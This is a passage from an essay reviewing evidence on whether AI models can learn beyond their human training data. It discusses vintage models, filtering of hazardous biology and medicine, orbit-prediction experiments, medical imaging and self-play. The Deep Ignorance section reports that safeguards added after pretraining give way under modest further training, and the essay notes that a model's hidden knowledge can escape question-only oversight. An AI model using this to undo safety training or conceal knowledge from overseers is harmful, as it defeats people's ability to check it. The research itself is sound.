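The causal argument still holds where nobody has made the relevant intervention and the record contains nothing similar. The record of interventions is also incomplete. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training data omits failures and the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. If twenty laboratories test a useless treatment and only the one with a lucky result publishes, the training data contains one success and no failures. Better inference from the published papers can correct for this bias in general, but it can't recover what happened in the other nineteen laboratories.

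### Relativity from a falling apple

Even when the data bears on a question, there may be very little of it. *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that very little data could be enough for a sufficiently capable mind. In the story, people who are on average much cleverer than us notice that stars have begun to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a single picture. They have ten years to study it before the next picture arrives. After a few pictures, they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

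Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he doesn't claim it would prefer the theory to Newton's. He accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But a photograph contains millions of bits, so counting bits doesn't settle how much a system could learn from its data.

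A computational physicist writing as titotal (2023) replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that most of the bits are irrelevant to deducing the theory. A 400-megapixel camera records nothing useful with the lens cap on. A superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions, but less and less from later ones.

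Three frames give only three positions, from which we can calculate one value for the apple's acceleration. We would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant.

The footage would also be misleading, because Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze exerts a force of 0.02 newtons on an apple, billions of times as much. Someone who knew only the video would reasonably conclude that apples don't attract each other.

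The video also could not establish how gravity depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect. Several simpler theories would fit the video just as well, such as that the ground exerts a constant force or that objects naturally accelerate downwards. To prefer Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to assume there is an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it.

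Henry Cavendish needed a heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the slightest draught to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Nobody could have made that measurement by accident. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are smaller still, and astronomers found them with telescopes. Both illustrations in titotal's post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could have detected either one in the pictures.

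The two writers disagree partly about what counts as success. titotal takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, and points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. The claim is wrong on that reading. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker and harder to refute, because a mind that tried every simple mathematical theory would eventually reach Einstein's. But reaching the theory would not be enough to know that it was true, and the apple would provide almost no help in choosing it from all the others.

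Unlike the mind at the webcam, a language model has training data that includes the results of Cavendish's experiment, centuries of astronomical records, and the output of many instruments built to isolate one effect at a time. titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained than the imaginary one, and could draw conclusions from the same information much faster than people did. The quantity of training data therefore matters less than whether anyone has made an observation that distinguishes the theories in question.

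### Galileo and the majority

Felin and Holweg think that a model would fail to recognise the right theory even when that theory is in its training data. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to popular textbooks, put the Earth at the centre of the universe. If asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would call him delusional. It would be more likely to endorse Brahe's astrology, which was popular at the time. Felin and Holweg argue that a model can tell true beliefs from false ones only by how often people repeat them.

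They have a point, because pooling many sources doesn't help when the sources share their mistakes, as the astronomers of 1633 mostly did.

However, the model learns to predict more than answers to questions about Galileo. By 1633, Kepler had published his laws and a set of planetary tables based on them, and Galileo had reported that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system. As with Brahe's journal, the model would predict new observations better by using Kepler's ellipses, however many authors preferred Ptolemy's circles. Unless it relied on rules of thumb, the model might use Kepler's theory to predict where Mars will be but state Ptolemy's when asked for its opinion. This would be latent knowledge, which an overseer who only asked questions would miss.

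The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* points out that human judges in the Inquisition reached the same verdict as the imaginary model. If the model fails the test, so do most educated people of Galileo's time. This doesn't fully answer Felin and Holweg, because they compare the model with Galileo, not with his judges.

Hunter also replies that a prompt can make a model take up unpopular ideas. When he told Claude 3 Sonnet to play a creative scientist, it argued that an ordinary table might have some form of awareness. But this example rather helps the other side. A model that can produce unpopular ideas still has to tell correct ones, such as Galileo's, from claims like the one about the table, and nothing in Hunter's example helps it do that.

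Felin and Holweg allow in a footnote that future AI systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they consider unique to humans. Researchers can test the 1633 case by training vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) argues from a case in which the data did not contain the right theory. He distinguishes three kinds of inference: induction, which finds a general rule in many examples; deduction, which works out what follows from given premises; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that new physics requires.

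His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. Experiments had confirmed one of its central assumptions, that gravity accelerates all objects equally, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, so its training would not have pushed it to replace Newton's theory.

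According to Zahavy, Einstein started from a thought experiment. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a person in a closed box accelerating through empty space feels something indistinguishable from it. Einstein concluded that gravity and the effect of acceleration are the same phenomenon. Zahavy argues that this took an imagination rooted in bodily experience. He suggests that AI may need simulated worlds it can act in, such as later versions of DeepMind's Genie, before it can do anything similar.

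Zahavy concedes that a current AI system could plausibly derive general relativity if it started with Einstein's physical assumptions. He also thinks it could find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the correct equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, which took two years to correct. Recent AI proofs of famous theorems don't contradict Zahavy's argument, because mathematicians had already chosen the axioms and stated the problems.

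Zahavy is right that prediction error alone can't always lead to a better theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes an earlier example. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought light travelled through. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein later proposed special relativity. Both accounts fit the result, so a model scored only on predicting the measurement would not improve its score by switching from one to the other.

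A learner that also prefers shorter explanations would have some reason to choose between them. Zahavy objects that a theory's simplicity often becomes visible only once the theory is complete. Einstein had to adopt a much more complicated geometry on the way to general relativity, and a system that looked for the shortest explanation at each step might have settled for the undiscovered planet.

But Einstein's history suggests that a conflict between theories can be another signal. He was bothered that Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance while electromagnetism works through fields. Both theories were in the textbooks. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code, and doubts only that it could come up with the right repair.

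His example is also a problem for the claim that training data sets the limit. If Einstein made his jump without new measurements, a shortage of measurements would not have stopped a model from making it. The facts he started from, about falling bodies and the behaviour of light, were all in print. If a model trained on the same literature couldn't have made the jump, the cause would be how it learns or reasons. Developers might be able to change that without collecting more data, or they might need the simulated worlds that Zahavy proposes.

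Zahavy's paper reports no experiment on whether current models lack the capacity for abduction. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes that capacity as poorly understood and introduces a test for it. The small success with the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin shows that a model can sometimes infer a hidden explanation when its training has already supplied the candidates, whereas Einstein had to come up with his own.

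Such a jump would also be hard for anyone else to assess at the time. Suppose a model had proposed in 1912 that gravity bends light and slows clocks, as Einstein did that year. The proposal would have contradicted the most successful theory in physics. Physicists could have checked its algebra, but they couldn't have checked the claim itself until astronomers measured the Sun's bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919.

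## Experiments that withhold knowledge from training data

If a model can learn only what its training data contains, removing a subject from the data should keep the model from learning it. Researchers have tested this by filtering a subject out of the data, by training only on text from before a chosen year, and by training a model on the motion of planets without including information about gravity.

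The results depend on what evidence stays in the data. Filtering out medicine also removes most of the evidence a model could have used to work it out. A library that stops in 1911 lacks general relativity but has nearly all the physics that Einstein started from. If a model stays ignorant of medicine, that supports H1, the premise that a model learns from a finite human record. It tells us little about H3, the premise that continuing patterns can't lead well beyond the record. Testing H3 requires data that omits a conclusion but keeps the evidence for it.

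### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to try to stop models from learning some biology that might help people make weapons. They used an existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, to draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. The 91.58 per cent of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these words passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then identify which of the rest were harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training.

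The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For most of the training, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had caught, accepting the loss of some harmless biology. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. To measure the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing, and the filtered models scored much lower.

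The filtered models resisted learning the subject through as many as 300 million tokens of further training on it, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining withstood. Those other models had been trained on text about the subject and then trained to suppress it, so the knowledge was probably still in their parameters. An overseer who asked both kinds of model the same questions might get equally poor answers, even though only the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

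Some text about the subject must have survived, because the filter let through pages with a single keyword. GPT-2 learned some French even though only one part in 4,000 of its training data was still French after filtering, but these models did not learn much biology from what remained. This is possibly because even a little French text repeats the same common words and grammar many times, while a fact about a virus may appear only once and not help a model learn anything else.

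The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, so a filtered model that can search the web may be able to find and use what it was missing.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. For comparison, they also filtered whole documents.

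They expressed the damage in terms of computing power. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of the computing power available, so token filtering set the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of one with about 20 million parameters, and document filtering to about 330 million. Since 20 million is smaller than any model they trained, the 7,000 figure presumably involves some extrapolation.

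The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also had them answer commonly searched health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

The penalty grew with the size of the model. This is evidence against the expectation that more capable models will fill such gaps by inference, because the gap should have narrowed if the larger models had been reconstructing medicine from biology and everyday text. But 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and the trend could change in larger models. Medical exams also test many facts that a student has to look up, such as which drug treats which infection. Even an excellent reasoner would struggle to work these out from the rest of the training data.

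### A model that stops in 1930

In principle, training data can be filtered more cleanly by date than by subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

They gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured the penalty for each, in bits per byte of text. The penalty rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with other events, in which the penalty averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before talkie's cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. For a description 60 bytes long, the difference is about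 28 bits, so talkie would give the later event a probability about 270 million times lower.

H1 predicts this, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Wars and elections depend on so many accidents that even a very clever reader in 1930 could not have foreseen those of the 1960s. Some of the rise may also come from new words and names.

Inventions are a better test of H3, because much of what an inventor needs is already in print. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether vintage models can arrive at ideas published after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In a simpler experiment, they tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one.

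Researchers tested whether vintage models, which are trained only on old text, could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave the models 100 attempts at each of a set of problems. The models solved a few, and larger ones did slightly better, but models trained on web pages did far better. Every correct program was either one simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. One example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

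Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that gets 100 attempts could also find a one-character change by chance.

Poor text quality also limits talkie. The researchers trained a second model with the same design and computing power on modern web pages from FineWeb. It did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and differences in subject matter between the two collections explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. If talkie fails to invent something, the reason may be transcription errors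 in its copy of the relevant patent.

### What the filters let through

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws. It might just have guessed his presidency, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but it could not have guessed the name of the Agricultural Adjustment Act. Its training data must have included some later text. The model dated two of the laws two years late and gave 1937 as the end of Roosevelt's presidency, so either there was little of this text or the model retained it poorly.

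Levine and colleagues built a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged. The 13-billion-parameter model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The people who assembled the data did not know this material was there until the model's answers revealed it.

Luo and colleagues found how such leaks can happen. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. It could still generate text stating that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were volumes from two long-running series. The catalogue may date every volume by the year its series began, so a post-1918 volume on American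 minerals was listed under 1882, and a recent journal of the House of Representatives was listed under 1789.

They also questioned several vintage models about events before and after their training cutoffs. Another AI model graded the answers. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it added at least one accurate detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after it |
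|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column may greatly understate how much leaked, because it measures only what the models can recall. TypewriterLM gives correct answers for only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, so it would probably fail on most leaked events too. The models that recall more of the earlier events also recall more of the later ones. The differences in the last column are based on a handful of questions, but they are consistent with Luo and colleagues' concern that leaks will become a bigger problem as vintage models grow.

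A Chinese project had more trouble keeping later texts out of its training data. Open collections of old Chinese texts carry no publication dates, so *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) at first dated each book by the first dynasty it mentioned. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840, it started to write the next one, which began in 1851.

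Liu then re-dated and cleaned the collection. A search for the words that the cleaning rules target found almost nothing, but this showed only that the rules had run. A search for other signs of later writing found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests of the new model revealed none of this. An overseer can catch a leak by asking the right question, as with Roosevelt, but a model that passes every test may still have been trained on text that its makers believe they removed.

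### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for general AI by training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *Nature* has since reported on several such attempts. They remain well short of an Einstein-like breakthrough, according to an account of the report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

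Machina Mirabilis is a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. He hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, and wrote plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

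The models were given the evidence but not the conclusion, so this failure does bear on H3. Hla had even supplied the kind of imaginative jump that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. But Hla's models are weak. One of them, GPT-1900 (in the table above), could add a correct detail about fewer than one in seven events from before its cutoff. A model that retains so little of its training data is unlikely to build a new theory from it.

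A success would be hard to interpret too. *Nature* began in 1869, so a filter with TypewriterLM's flaw would let in the journal's reports on the eclipse of 1919. Even a single page about curved space could let the model recall the theory instead of discovering it. Einstein had also published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent by 1911. A model with Hassabis's cutoff would start from that idea, so even a success without leaked text would not refute Zahavy. An earlier cutoff would test the jump more strictly, but it would leave the model with less physics and less text.

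The supply of old text is a more basic obstacle. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Developers now train ordinary models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed. Levine's group planned to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but Liu's list of vintage models from October 2026 does not include a successor to talkie. For now, researchers can run the Einstein test only on models far weaker than the ones whose abilities are in dispute.

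Those stronger models were trained on modern science, so they can't be used for this test, but they can work on problems that are still open. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. 张 reports that the MIT researcher Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of only searching through cases. Mullainathan adds that the system still combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature and did not leap to something apparently unrelated, as Einstein did.

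### Orbits without gravity

Mullainathan also helped run the best-known experiment on whether a model can find a physical law by predicting its effects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. The data did not include forces or masses. On solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

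Kepler's ellipses also predict positions very well without any notion of force. Newton's law goes further, because it applies to problems that have nothing to do with tracing an orbit. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had found the law should need only a few examples to learn a new task based on it. They trained theirs a little further to give the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. A separate program then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. The right one is

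F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On one sample of solar systems, the program's best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. On four other samples it found four other formulas, all of them wrong. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that could see the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

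A search program produced the double-cosine formula to summarise the model's bad answers, so it should not be taken as a law the model had learned. But the experiment shows that whatever the model used to predict positions was of little help with forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello until their top choice was nearly always legal, then trained them to draw the board. The boards they drew often had pieces in the wrong places but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move.

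These results weaken the example of Brahe's journal. A model trained on the journal might well learn Kepler's laws but not Newton's, because Kepler's would leave almost no training penalty to remove.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked it to predict the force at the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the missing step was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and those models are now well out of date.

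### Whether the data or the learner fell short

Sometimes a model can't learn a law because the data doesn't contain enough information to identify it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If an object moves in a perfect circle, its distance from the centre never changes, so both forces can produce exactly the same motion. Even an endless recording without errors wouldn't be enough to tell which force is acting. Placing the object twice as far out would distinguish them, because gravity would pull it a quarter as hard as before and the spring-like force would pull it twice as hard.

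Vafa and colleagues did not have this problem, because their data contained evidence of which force was acting. Their simulated planets moved in ellipses of many shapes and sizes. A spring-like force also produces ellipses, but it pulls towards the centre of the ellipse, whereas under gravity the sun is off to one side. The model didn't need this evidence to predict well.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's design caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, nothing in the model indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. Without a good map, it couldn't work out distances, so it couldn't find a law that depends on them.

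They changed three things. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the positions it trained on, so that it would learn to cope with its own mistakes. And they limited how far back it could look. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A model that can look back over a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and theirs did. When Liu and colleagues let it see only the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to the gravitational force.

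So a network of the same general type could learn either Kepler's description or Newton's from recordings of orbits, depending on how much of the past it used. That counts against the view that data alone determines what a model can learn. But the researchers gave the network considerable help. They used simpler data, with one planet at a time and a sun of constant mass. They also restricted the network to the recent past because they knew this was enough to determine a planet's motion, which is itself an important part of Newtonian mechanics. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

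Large language models can now look for laws more directly, by writing formulas and testing them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 of them and found that a model can fit the data well without recovering the correct law, and vice versa. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fitted the Keeling curve, a long record of carbon dioxide in the air, better than the reference solution did, but recovered only the trend part of the hidden law. In an optics task, it recovered the whole law but fitted the data worse than the reference.

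Knowledge of published science can also keep models from finding a different law. In one task, the hidden law was a changed version of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs. All 14 models recovered the published form, and none found the full hidden law. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake when it answered Istanbul instead of Ankara.

*Unsatz* (2026) tests AI agents on 80 small invented worlds, each with its own laws. No training document could have stated these laws, because the worlds did not exist before. An agent chooses experiments, sees the results and has to write a program that predicts the results of further experiments. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24 each. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a collection of older statistical methods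 and neural networks solved 14 between them.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only repeat or blend known cases, although the agents had the advantage of running their own experiments. In most failed attempts, the agent had collected enough data but had never written down a law of the right form. When the researchers fitted the true law's constants to the agent's own measurements, the result passed the hidden tests in 268 of the 490 failed attempts. Better measurements seldom rescued a failed attempt. On worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, the researchers refitted the other agents' failed programs to data from its experiments, and only 11 of 197 then passed.

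## Learning from measurements, self-play and tested answers

The agents in *Unsatz* could run experiments in their invented worlds, so they had a source of knowledge besides human writing. The human-ceiling argument leaves out such sources. Its premise H1 describes a record that people made, and H5 assumes that people rate the answers. But networks can also learn from measurements, from games against themselves, and from attempts that a program marks right or wrong.

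### What networks found in medical images

Eye doctors can't tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, along with facts such as each patient's age, blood pressure and sex. When tested on two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both.

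AUC, or "area under the curve", is here the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing would give 0.5. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports it as 97 per cent accuracy, but accuracy is a different measure. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues repeated the experiment with less data in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), and their network was right 82.9 per cent of the time. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), and its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere.

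At first nobody knew which features the networks were using. Ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced the prediction. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but didn't show which of its features mattered.

Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. Each cell in a woman's body normally switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and would lack the pattern, but the network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female. The researchers then covered parts of other photographs with grey squares to see when the network's answer changed. This drew their attention to the angles between the blood vessels near the optic disc. They taught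 people to use these angles in an online quiz, and the 210 who finished it got 54 per cent right on average, slightly better than guessing.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success. They looked at visualisations of what their own network responded to, wrote down 14 possible differences between men and women, and measured each one in 100 new retinal photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again in another 400 photographs. Men's retinas had longer vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then asked 26 ophthalmologists to pick the man's photograph from each pair. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time before a 15-minute lesson on these differences and 65.9 per cent afterwards. People who had never worked with such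 photographs did as well.

We can roughly compare the doctors' score of 66 per cent with the AUC of 0.97 for Poplin's networks, because picking the man's photograph from a pair measures the same thing as AUC. The doctors came close to the small network they had learned from, which had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. Much of what the stronger networks use is still unexplained. Yamashita and colleagues predicted sex with 80.4 per cent accuracy in people over 40 from 42 measured features, but they think these features may not capture all the differences between the sexes.

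The results for race are harder to interpret. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. The networks' AUC on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists generally believe they can't see race in an X-ray.

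The researchers ruled out the obvious explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, adds that networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

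Later work has found some of the cues. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, note that the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest contributes a lot, and that the number of pixels in each shade of grey carries some of the signal by itself. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the predictions largely to such non-biological differences. An expert panel in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) also pointed to visible anatomy, including the position of the collarbones. In that study, the X-rays passed from front to back in 75.9 per cent of White patients' images and 68.9 per cent of Black patients', so direction alone can't account for an AUC above 0.9. The networks have probably learned facts about both bodies and how hospitals take pictures.

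In both cases, the researchers could score every answer without knowing how to get it from the image, because someone had already recorded the patient's sex or race. But the score doesn't show how the network got the answer, and a network that had learned a hospital's practices could score as well as one that had learned anatomy. Banerjee and colleagues worry about a diagnostic system that used race to misclassify Black patients, because radiologists looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice. Sutariya and Petersen point out that a network able to detect race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis, and the evidence they review suggests that diagnostic networks use race only slightly, if at all.

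These networks learned something that no doctor had written down. Under H3, going well beyond the record requires new observations, and cameras and X-ray machines supplied them. The results are therefore consistent with H3, but they show that people can make an observation without understanding what is in it.

### How a program can outgrow human games

Self-play needs no observations of the world, though DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned from human experts' games before it learned from games against itself. According to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), it used one kind of network to choose moves and another to judge positions.

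Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and the rules of Go. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a number v for who is likely to win. A search program then tries out many continuations, spending more of its effort on those that look promising. Let π(a) be the share of the search devoted to move a. The program picks its moves according to π, plays both sides to the end of the game, and applies the rules to see who won. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training reduces

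(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The first part teaches the network to judge positions. The second is the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, except that the network predicts the search's choice instead of a person's. Suppose the network gives a move 10 per cent, but the search looks further ahead and devotes 60 per cent of its effort to that move. Training pushes the network's 10 per cent towards 60. The next search then starts from a better guess and can improve on it again.

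AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator, but it imitates a player slightly stronger than itself, and that player improves as AlphaGo Zero does. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports that in three days it invented strategies that people had never found.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the design to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The same learning method works for different games, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

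McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

Researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, and searched for a direction in its internal numbers that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between strong human players. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's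 move more often after studying.

The study had only four players, and practice could explain part of their improvement. Their scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether its moves were best. However, AlphaZero's strength is good evidence for its moves, and anyone can test that strength by playing against it. The study is unusual because the researchers extracted concepts from a network without first knowing what to look for, and the results suggest that grandmasters can learn some of them.

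Self-play works this well because the rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Few questions outside games have rules that determine the right answer.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checking

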